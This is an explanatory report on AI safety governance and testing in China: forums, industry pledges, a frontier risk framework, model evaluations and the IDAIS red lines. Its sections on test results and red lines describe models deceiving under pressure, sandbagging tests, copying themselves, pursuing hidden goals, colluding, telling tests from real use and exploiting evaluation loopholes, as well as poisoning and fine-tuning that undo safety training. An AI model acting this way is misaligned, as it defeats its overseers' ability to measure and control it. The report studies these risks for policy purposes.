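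During the conference, Concordia AI released reports on AI safety in China and Singapore, and a risk-management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also co-hosted a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A year later, the public programme included emergency response.

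### July 2026: agents

Concordia AI renamed the event the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum for its meeting on 19 July 2026. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Wang Chen and Gao Boyuan (2026) reported for the state broadcaster CCTV, in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, that the forum brought together more than 20 experts and had three themes: monitoring the risks of frontier AI, loss of control over agents and how to manage an emergency, and risk management from a global perspective.

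Concordia AI lists five speakers in the title of its August recap. Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, had all spoken in 2024. The other two were Alondra Nelson, an American social scientist who once led the White House science office, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology. According to the recap, they spoke about open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download its trained model and can't take it back afterwards. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, a process Gao Wen had described in 2021.

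Bengio told the forum that protective measures might not keep up with the models' growing abilities. *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (*Economic Information Daily* 经济参考报, 2026) is the fullest outside account and includes an interview with Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University. Du objected that most people think only about regulating the AI itself. An agent connects a model to data, tools, permissions and a company's procedures, and a fault in any of them can spread to the others. In finance, electricity or government, he said, "usable" does not mean "safe to use". His argument would make the bank or power company that installs an agent partly responsible, whereas thresholds for dangerous models mostly concern the developer.

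The dispute over open weights was clearer at the Science Frontiers forum two days earlier. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, said he strongly favoured openness in principle and found it hard to imagine a future in which powerful AI was closed and outsiders knew nothing about how it worked, but he conceded that some knowledge could be too dangerous to spread. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge suggested that developers remove the most dangerous material on pandemics before training, because knowledge is hard to remove from a model afterwards. He also suggested that cloud companies check the identity of anyone who wants to use high-risk abilities. Identity checks do little once people have downloaded a model to their own machines, so filtering the training data matters more for open weights.

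Concordia AI and its partners released five pieces of work at their forum, according to CCTV. These included a new version of Concordia AI's risk-monitoring platform, a database of more than 200 tests and a draft report on emergency response, open for comment. No company has to act on any of the five, so CCTV's reporters were too generous in describing them together as a complete system of AI safety management.

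### Did the forum lead or follow?

The 2024 and 2026 programmes show what moved to the centre and what dropped out of the main themes.

| Subject | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Part of one roundtable | In the title, and part of one of three themes |
| Recursive self-improvement | A worry that a Peking University researcher raised on a panel | One of the recap's headline subjects |
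| Open weights | One speaker's case that openness helps safety | One of the recap's headline subjects |
| Cyberattack | No session; speakers discussed misuse in general | One of five risks that the monitoring platform tracks |
| Emergency response | A call by Bengio for early warning | Part of one theme, with a draft report |
| National approaches to regulation | A full session with Chinese, French, Singaporean and American speakers | Not a theme of its own |
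| Share of spending on safety | Proposals of 10 per cent and one-third | Not among the themes |

The forum mostly took up concerns about agents and cyberattack that others had already raised. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel with Bengio and Nelson, at which Bengio singled out the rapid rise of autonomous agents. Chinese regulators issued guidance on agents in May, and agents were a main topic across the whole conference in July. A group of Chinese and Western scientists had also met in London in April. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院), reports their warning that groups with limited skills might master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

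Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that an official standards body had already published guidelines on emergency response, but that these mentioned frontier risks only briefly. The 2026 draft report therefore addressed a subject the state had already chosen, but concentrated on frontier risks, which the guidelines had barely covered.

Yang Yaodong of Peking University raised recursive self-improvement at Concordia AI's forum in 2024, a year before Zheng, a more senior speaker, did so from the Main Forum. Gao had published the idea three years before Yang raised it.

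Much of this overlap comes from the guest list. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 members of the steering committee for a report on safety research that followed a scientific meeting in May. Seven of them, including Tse, had spoken or moderated at the Shanghai forum in 2024. People who meet several times a year in London, Delhi, Singapore and Shanghai tend to arrive with the same worries. The Shanghai meeting adds a Chinese audience and some Chinese press coverage. The Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报) ran a short item on agents that deceive their users, *偷改权限、删记录……中外AI专家* (2026), which quoted the head of Concordia AI's monitoring project, who had written that frontier models were already fairly good at breaking into computer systems.

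### Xi Jinping and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi Jinping opened the conference two days before the 2026 forum. The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* describes this as the first time a Chinese president had addressed WAIC in person. Premier Li Qiang had come in 2024 and 2025, and nobody of his rank had attended before then. Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. He also objected to the "overstretching" of national security, which Fortune (2026) places in the context of American restrictions on China's access to advanced technology.

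For people who work on catastrophic risk, the most important word in Xi's speech was *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known reference to this risk specifically in AI. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment as foreign researchers understand it, because "control", like *anquan*, has several meanings in Chinese policy. One leading safety researcher, quoted in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, was less cautious and joked that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me". In the same collection, however, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that people close to the regulators still described safety as security and control of information, and that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

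Graylin relies on unnamed contacts, but his evidence is about what regulators and companies do, while Arcesati and the researcher were interpreting a speech. A leader can adopt a term well before his officials change their inspections. Speakers at Concordia AI's forum used the term two years before Xi did, but so did many other people in China.

China also used the week to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Li had proposed it at the 2025 conference but gave few details. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. The reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

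Graylin sets out two views of WAICO. The first is that China wants to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. The second is that WAICO's training and computing power would complement a fund that the UN has proposed for the same purposes. He thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes WAICO is gaining traction. Its first commitments are about access to AI, so the scientists at Concordia AI's forum would still need to take any proposal for limits on dangerous models elsewhere.

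### The forums next door

Tsinghua University's governance institute, I-AIIG, held its own forum on 18 July, the day before Concordia AI's. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports more than 300 participants and over 150,000 online views, the most in the four years the institute has held a forum. The guests included Alexander De Croo, the head of the UN Development Programme, and a former president of Mongolia. Several UN agencies supported the event.

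Most of the programme at Tsinghua's forum was about development. Xue Lan, who also spoke at Concordia AI's forum, presented a draft index of 92 countries' ability to turn computing power, data and talent into economic and social value. An industry association launched a safety rating for AI in cars. The forum also covered a framework for governing the risks of agents, but speakers spent more time on helping poorer countries catch up. An official from one of those countries would probably have found this more useful than a discussion of recursive self-improvement. The institute discussed frontier safety and critical infrastructure at a separate closed-door evening meeting.

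A Fudan University centre also addressed extreme risks at WAIC. At a forum on 17 July, it released a report on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released*, 2026). Concordia AI's forum differed in giving most of its programme to catastrophic risk and in releasing test results and tools as well as reports.

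### Only acceptable questions?

A sceptic could object, with some justification, that a forum at a state showcase will only discuss what the state is happy to hear. Concordia AI's long account of the 2024 forum records no debate about censorship, state surveillance or military AI. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy who attended in 2026, noticed "careful language on stage" from officials and academics at the leadership speeches. Loss of control over AI is also a convenient danger for the hosts to discuss, because nobody in government has to take the blame for it.

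Concordia AI also leaves military AI out of its published reports, so the topic may have been absent from the forum because it falls outside the organisation's scope. Sacks also found that the smaller forums she attended discussed how to govern agents in more depth, including whether an agent should have legal status and who is liable for it.

Speakers at WAIC have said things that were awkward for their hosts. In 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory's own safety lead agreed with the rest of a panel that existing methods don't make models safe. On 17 July 2026, the same day that Xi praised open source from the main stage, Mindermann called for limits on what open models learn. He spoke at a forum whose guiding unit was the science ministry, and the ministry's newspaper printed his proposals.

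Speakers at the forum have real freedom to discuss technical questions, including some with large commercial consequences, though less than a foreign critic would like. In the published accounts, they criticise techniques, testing methods and the speed of development, but none of them names a Chinese ministry or company as the problem. Concordia AI, however, has criticised Chinese developers by name in print.

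## From company pledges to a risk framework and model testing

A safety pledge gives critics a fairer standard for judging an AI developer than one the developer never accepted. On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley Park, the UK government announced that 16 AI companies had signed a common set of safety commitments, which it called a world first. One of them was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Fourteen months later, China had a domestic pledge with many more signatures, a written procedure for managing severe risks and a first set of test results. Concordia AI helped to write the procedure and contributed to the tests, but the pledge came from an industry alliance close to the state.

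### What companies promised in Seoul

The companies' main promise was to decide in advance when they would stop developing or releasing a model. Paragraph II of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. Paragraph IV commits each company to set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or release the model if no safeguard can bring the risk back down.

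In the other six paragraphs, which support these two, companies promise to assess risks before release and, where appropriate, during training, to give named people responsibility for the work, and to tell the public how they are keeping their promises. Each signatory also had to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Companies face no penalty for missing the deadline, and each chooses its own thresholds. A company can therefore keep its pledge by setting a threshold it expects never to reach. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers on safety, thought Meta had set its threshold for action too high.

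Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer does not take the companies' absence as proof that they lacked interest. By spring 2025, Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories.

### The alliance's version

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), founded in 2017, gave Chinese companies a way to make similar promises at home. Its members include leading technology companies and universities, though CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, manages it. In May 2019 the alliance released a draft pledge on "self-discipline", which DigiChina translated and found fairly general.

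Companies had some reason to take even a general pledge seriously, because it might give them early notice of a regulation. Singer traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations that the alliance developed in 2019 and 2020, led by CAICT officials.

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, as well as Zhipu, which had already signed in Seoul. The Chinese text has six commitments. The table compares them with the Seoul text, using Concordia AI's and Singer's accounts of the Chinese text.

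| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Fund a dedicated safety team |
| Testing | Assess risks throughout a model's life; use "red teams", who attack a model to find its weaknesses | Test rigorously, including with red teams |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk in advance, with examples | No comparable clause |
| Stopping | Do not develop or release a model that safeguards cannot keep below the thresholds | No comparable clause |
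| Security | Protect unreleased models from hackers and insiders | Protect data, and AI software and hardware |
| Transparency | Report publicly on progress; share sensitive details with governments | Be more transparent and allow outside oversight |
| Research | Give priority to risks to society | Study frontier safety, especially for agents and robots |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | Take appropriate safety measures |
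| Deadline | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | CAICT asked for details by 15 March 2025 |

Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. In his view, China often adopts international ideas this way, first launching a domestic version in the Party's own language, as it did with the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Bletchley.

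The two rows without a comparable clause matter most for catastrophic risk. A company can fund a safety team, test its model, find that it is dangerous and release it anyway without breaking any of the six Chinese commitments. Singer suggests that thresholds looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and wanted to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. Another plausible explanation is that seventeen competitors had to agree on one text, and a promise to stop is the hardest kind to agree on.

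CAICT's follow-up went further than the alliance's text. CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets. According to Concordia AI, it also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. Both frameworks are built around thresholds.

### The 2025 revision, and DeepSeek

CAICT and its partners presented a revised text at the World AI Conference in July 2025, under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now committed companies to preventing risks "in frontier fields" and paying more attention to the abuse of AI in high-risk situations, but the drafters did not define the frontier risks. They also removed the references to agents and robots, a year before agents became a main subject of the conference. They added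 a seventh commitment, on international exchanges about safety.

Concordia AI reported that five more companies had signed the pledge: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. They broadened the pledge's membership, but none is best known for building frontier models.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek signed the revision. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary from October 2025, describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round. Concordia AI, however, reports that the website for the commitments showed the five newcomers joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Both accounts can be right if the site carried over the old signatures and DeepSeek never endorsed the new text. CAICT may also have presented the revision as a plan for further work and not yet sought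 new signatures, in which case DeepSeek's absence means little. DeepSeek certainly signed in 2024, but there is no good evidence that it signed the revision. Its absence is weak evidence that it had turned against the pledge.

### Who has kept the promises

Compliance with the Seoul deadline is easy to check because signatories had to publish a framework. AI Frontiers found that compliance was patchy around the world and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments by October 2025.

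The Frontier Model Forum's list of 12 published frameworks also includes none from China, though it has ones from South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared eight developers and named a framework for each of the five Western companies but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu (now Z.AI).

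Companies can also show effort in ways other than publishing a framework. The institute's reviewers noted in December 2025 that Z.AI had shared more about how it assesses risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey for its July 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but neither did xAI or the French company Mistral.

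It is much harder to say whether companies have kept the alliance's commitments. By July 2025 CAICT had published short summaries of 43 practices companies used to carry them out, but Concordia AI found that the summaries were generic and lacked detail about individual companies. A promise to "strengthen" something is also nearly impossible to break. Concordia AI's brief of 15 October 2026 lists a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. These suggest that some Chinese developers are doing safety work, though not necessarily because of a pledge.

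In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for open-weight models. It may be the closest a Chinese signatory has come to meeting the Seoul promise, although it was 21 months late. It is advice for developers in general, however, and does not commit Z.AI to particular thresholds for its own models.

### Six steps from a danger to a response

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which brought back the thresholds that the alliance had left out. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. The word "severe" matters to that claim, because CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), published in the same month as the alliance's pledge, had already offered industry a four-part procedure covering overall governance and then the identification,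 assessment and handling of risks.

The Shanghai framework has six stages, which the partners kept in version 2.0 of July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the guide that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, covers each of these stages.

A developer first identifies risks, which fall into four groups: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks that arise when many systems interact. It then sets two kinds of threshold. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is a concrete situation that could lead to that outcome and so serves as an early warning.

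To draw these lines, the developer considers three things together, which the framework abbreviates as E-T-C:

- The deployment environment (E) is where and how people use the model, including who supervises it.
- The threat source (T) is whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model's own faulty goals.
- The enabling capability (C) is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. The most useful capabilities to watch are bottlenecks, without which the plan fails.

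In the third stage, risk analysis, the developer tests the model to see whether it has crossed a yellow line. Testing starts before development and continues after release. The fourth stage, evaluation, places the model in a zone. A green model can be released with ordinary precautions and continued monitoring. A yellow one needs stronger safeguards, special authorisation and controlled deployment. For a red one, the developer must suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk. The fifth stage, mitigation, consists of the safeguards, and the developer repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable. The last stage, governance, covers the committees and lines of responsibility that make sure the developer carries out the other stages.

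Suppose a model is very good at laboratory biology. Its developer identifies misuse as the risk, since a group that wants to make a biological weapon could ask the model why an experiment keeps failing. The red line might be that the model gives such a group the help it needs to succeed. The yellow line might be that the model reliably finds errors in laboratory procedures that would normally stop anyone without training. In this example, the environment is a public chatbot, the threat source is a small group with some money but little expertise, and the bottleneck capability is troubleshooting.

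Testers give the model faulty procedures and count how many errors it finds. They also ask openly dangerous questions to see whether it refuses. If the model does as well as a trained biologist but usually refuses dangerous requests, the developer would place it in the yellow zone, check the identity of users who want advanced biology features, filter inputs and outputs, and test again. If testers could still get dangerous help easily, the developer would keep the model off the market.

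Unlike the alliance's pledge, the framework provides a decision procedure, but much of it depends on judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the dimensions together, with no separate pass mark for each. Two careful teams could look at the same biology results and choose different zones, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a developer had chosen the wrong one. Neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia AI can make a company use the framework.

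### Eighteen models, no red lines crossed

Shanghai AI Laboratory immediately applied the method to existing models and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Concordia AI's technical staff contributed to the report, which covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The rest came from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anyone could download 13 of the 18.

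The testers first measured general capability with 12 benchmarks in coding, mathematics, reasoning and other areas, so they could compare it with risk. They then tested seven areas of risk.

| Risk area | What the tests examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden "flag"; turning a software flaw into a working attack unaided | No model crossed the yellow line |
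| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; dangerous knowledge, and refusal to share it | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
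| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a set goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The testers did not assign collusion a zone because they could not judge that risk from a model's capability alone. They also found that newer models were gradually becoming less safe in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

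The persuasion result exposes a problem with the framework. If most models were in the yellow zone, most needed controlled deployment. But people had already downloaded many of these models, and once an open model is released, its developer cannot control how others deploy it on their own computers.

The names of the tests can also mislead. According to the laboratory's description, the experiment for "uncontrolled AI research" was about hidden goals, not how well models can do AI research on their own. No model crossed the yellow line, but a model could pass this test and still be a very able AI researcher, which is the ability behind worries about recursive self-improvement.

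The selection of 18 models also omits Shanghai AI Laboratory's own models and any from Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul in May 2024.

Even so, this was a large step for China. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese testers had previously done little on strategic deception or weapons of mass destruction, and the laboratory used Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI safety institute. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the results as a sign that Chinese testing was converging with British and American work in the risks it covers and the methods it uses. AI Frontiers still judged Chinese evaluation far less mature than British or American evaluation.

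In a later round, the laboratory made the tests more realistic. It added 17 complex scenarios to its hacking benchmark and looked at agents that expand their own memory and tools. It found that reasoning models had become markedly better at persuasion. In the deception tests, mixing 1 to 5 per cent of bad data into a model's training was enough to make it dishonest about unrelated subjects. This could affect any company that adapts a model with data it hasn't checked carefully.

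### When nobody can take the model back

Tse and colleagues wrote the November 2026 guide for open models, which the original framework handled badly. The general framework's measures for a yellow model include checking users' identities, filtering what they type and monitoring how they use the model, but the developer can't apply any of these once someone has downloaded it.

They propose that developers judge an open model by the most dangerous version a skilled outsider could make from it, and set its thresholds at a lower level of measured capability than a closed model's. The invented biology model, which usually refused dangerous requests, could be yellow as a closed chatbot but might be red as a download, since someone could remove the refusals and republish the model for people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

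A model's refusals are easy to remove. The guide cites research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and other research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated advanced methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge. Ordinary users can even damage safety training by accident while adapting a model to harmless work. Developers should therefore attack their own models in these ways before release to get a better idea of the most the models can do, since normal questioning shows only a lower bound.

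Like Mindermann at the Shanghai conference, Tse and colleagues favour removing hazardous material from the data before training, which they consider one of the most durable defences. A user can still get around it by giving the model the missing knowledge through a search tool.

The guide's example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, the company first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The staged release gave defenders time to prepare, but it slowed Z.AI somewhat in a market where rivals release models every few weeks. The method is also limited because nobody can reverse the release once the weights are published.

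The guide adds a fourth dimension to E-T-C, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. This makes sense because a model that helps people order dangerous DNA matters less where every supplier screens its orders. It also makes the threshold harder to determine, because an open model spreads across borders immediately, and resilience in Shanghai does not help a country with weak hospitals and no DNA screening.

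A more worrying idea is "marginal risk", which Chris Meserole had recommended at the 2024 Shanghai forum. If a new open model only lets people do what they can already do cheaply with existing tools, the guide treats its added risk as minimal. Each developer can then justify its release by pointing to the previous developer's. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can add up to a large one and advise developers to review the trend periodically, but they do not say how much accumulated risk should stop the releases.

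The guide leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This is debatable, because a developer that discovers that a closed model tends to deceive can withdraw it, but copies of an open model will keep running. The guide makes almost the same point about other flaws, which spread to every product built on an open model and persist wherever users don't install the update.

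Z.AI helped write these rules, and it has an obvious interest in rules that allow open releases. In 2024 Concordia AI reported that it could find no published research behind Zhipu's talk of "superalignment", and two years later it was the company's co-author. Working together may well have achieved more with Z.AI than criticism would have. But because Concordia AI co-wrote the guide, someone else should judge whether Z.AI follows it.

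### An index of risk

A report on 18 models goes out of date within months, so Concordia AI built the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to repeat the measurements. At launch, the platform covered models from 15 developers in four risk areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

For each area, Concordia AI combines two scores into a Risk Index. The capability score measures how well a model does on tasks that could contribute to harm. The safety score measures how well it behaves, for example by refusing dangerous requests. The index goes up with capability and down with safety.

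Merging the two scores into one index can hide differences between models. In a simplified example, which is not Concordia AI's formula, the index is a model's capability multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it fails to refuse. A model with a capability of 80 that lets through 10 per cent scores 8, as does a model with a capability of 20 that lets through 40 per cent. If someone removes both models' safeguards, the first model's score rises to 80 and the second's only to 20. For open models in particular, the two separate scores are more useful than the index.

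Concordia AI reported the first results in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Over the previous year, the highest risk index recorded to date had risen by 31 per cent in cyber offence, 38 per cent in biology, 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. This measure can never fall, and a single high-risk model can raise it. Trends for individual developers were more mixed. The GPT and Claude models kept a low index in all four areas, while the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in some areas.

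Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One plausible reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A company can collect thousands of dangerous requests, teach its model to refuse them and measure the improvement. Teaching a model not to deceive is harder, because a model that has learned to hide its deception gets the same scores as an honest one. Companies may also feel more pressure to prevent misuse, because it draws press coverage and customer complaints, while loss of control has so far been discussed mostly in research papers.

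Concordia AI launched version 2.0 at its Shanghai forum on 19 July 2026. Its August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with 17 to 50 per cent in the first report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A large increase is plausible because models had become much more capable in the meantime. But Concordia AI had also changed how it measures risk, and the new version tracks five risks instead of four. If the new tests are harder or count different things, some of the increase is due to the change in method. Testing the same older models with both versions would give the cleanest comparison.

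Tse and colleagues write that frontier models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, which is a problem for all these measurements. The laboratory's tests in 2025 had already put some reasoning models in the yellow zone for deception and scheming, a category that includes deliberately doing badly in tests. A low score from such a model could mean that it lacks a dangerous capability or that it deliberately did badly. Better tests reduce this doubt but don't remove it. A high score is stronger evidence, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

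### CAICT's tests, with the names removed

CAICT began its own safety benchmark in April 2024, more than a year before the Shanghai tests, and works with the alliance to get companies to take part. Ding, who follows these tests in his newsletter, had earlier judged that it clearly stood out among three Chinese evaluations for its regular updates.

In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models for the safety of the code they write. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports one model at "controllable" risk, three at low, nine at medium and two at high. CAICT named the three companies but mostly withheld the results for individual models, so a buyer choosing a coding assistant could not tell which two were high-risk.

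CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 gave out 200 per cent more harmful content when users tried to trick it, but again did not name the model. It did name DeepSeek's R1. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6 per cent of R1's reasoning, the working-out that comes before an answer, and called this a new type of "content security" risk. As often happens with *anquan*, the tests mix the risk that a model helps attackers with the risk that it touches on forbidden subjects.

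Anonymity makes companies more willing to volunteer for these tests, because competitors can't use a bad result in their sales pitches. CAICT also gets access and cooperation that an outside group may not. According to the law professor Zhang Linghan, whose views Ding summarises, Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. A voluntary test that companies take part in is therefore worth having. But anonymity also removes most of the pressure to improve, since no customer or journalist can ask a company why it did badly.

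For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July and promised certificates and published results. The programme covers models, platforms for building them, AI in smartphones and how far AI can write code on its own. It is much broader than Concordia AI's platform and more useful to a company buying AI for everyday work. However, the tests that Ding picks out do not include biological weapons or loss of control, so the programme is less useful to someone worried about those risks.

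CAICT told industry in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), published in January 2026, that AI safety was becoming harder to test and that defences were still at an exploratory stage. Concordia AI, by contrast, names the model families it scores, so a developer can dispute its results in public. But it can test only what developers make available, while CAICT has a ministry's backing when it asks for more.

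## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of closed meetings that has produced five joint statements since October 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western experts signed a list of five "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI later used the term in their risk framework of July 2025.

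### Four founders and a small secretariat

Four computer scientists called the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Yao's worry about AI comes partly from his own field, the theory of computation, where researchers can often prove what an algorithm will do. In a July 2025 interview with Yicai Global, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he said that AI offers no such guarantees and that AGI was coming faster than expected.

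Zhang was president of the search company Baidu before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), he called it "crucial for governments and AI corporations to invest heavily" in safety research. His industry background made this harder to dismiss as an academic's complaint.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, organised the first meeting together with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its own account, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide, then a scholar at GovAI, signed the statement and handled the press. He and Conor McGurk later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum was still a FAR.AI project when it hosted the third meeting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness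 to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, but it does not name the donors. Concordia AI's disclosure has a similar gap. The public record doesn't show who paid for a meeting at the Aman Summer Palace, a luxury hotel in Beijing.

Each meeting lasts two to four days. The participants first discuss technical and policy questions in private, then agree on a statement and sign it. At the meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, they then presented it in person to officials, executives or other policymakers. The organisers publish the text in English and Chinese with a list of names, but no minutes, so outsiders can't tell who objected to which sentence or what the group dropped to reach agreement.

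### Oxford: approval before release

The first participants met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, dates the meeting to 18 to 20 October 2023. The participants released their statement on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened.

The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. Developers would also have to accept independent audits and share their risk assessments with the authorities. Any system that crossed a red line would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy, although the signatories did not yet say where the lines were. They also asked leading developers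 to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The Chinese version is slightly stricter. In the English version, developers "should" satisfy regulators that their most advanced models won't cross the red lines, while in the Chinese version they "must" (必须) prove it to obtain the regulators' approval (批准), which amounts to a licence. Chinese regulators already reviewed generative AI products before release, so requiring approval probably seemed less radical to Chinese readers than to American ones.

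Only four of the 19 signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi and BAAI's Zhang Hongjiang. Even four signatures were useful at the time because, as Sheehan writes, it had been unclear for most of the previous five years whether Chinese scientists shared Western fears about extreme risks.

### Beijing: five red lines

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, filled in the red lines. Those who signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) agreed, in substance, on the following:

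- **Replication and improvement.** An AI system should be unable to copy or improve itself unless people have given their explicit approval and are helping. Building another system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- **Power.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
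- **Cyberattack.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines.

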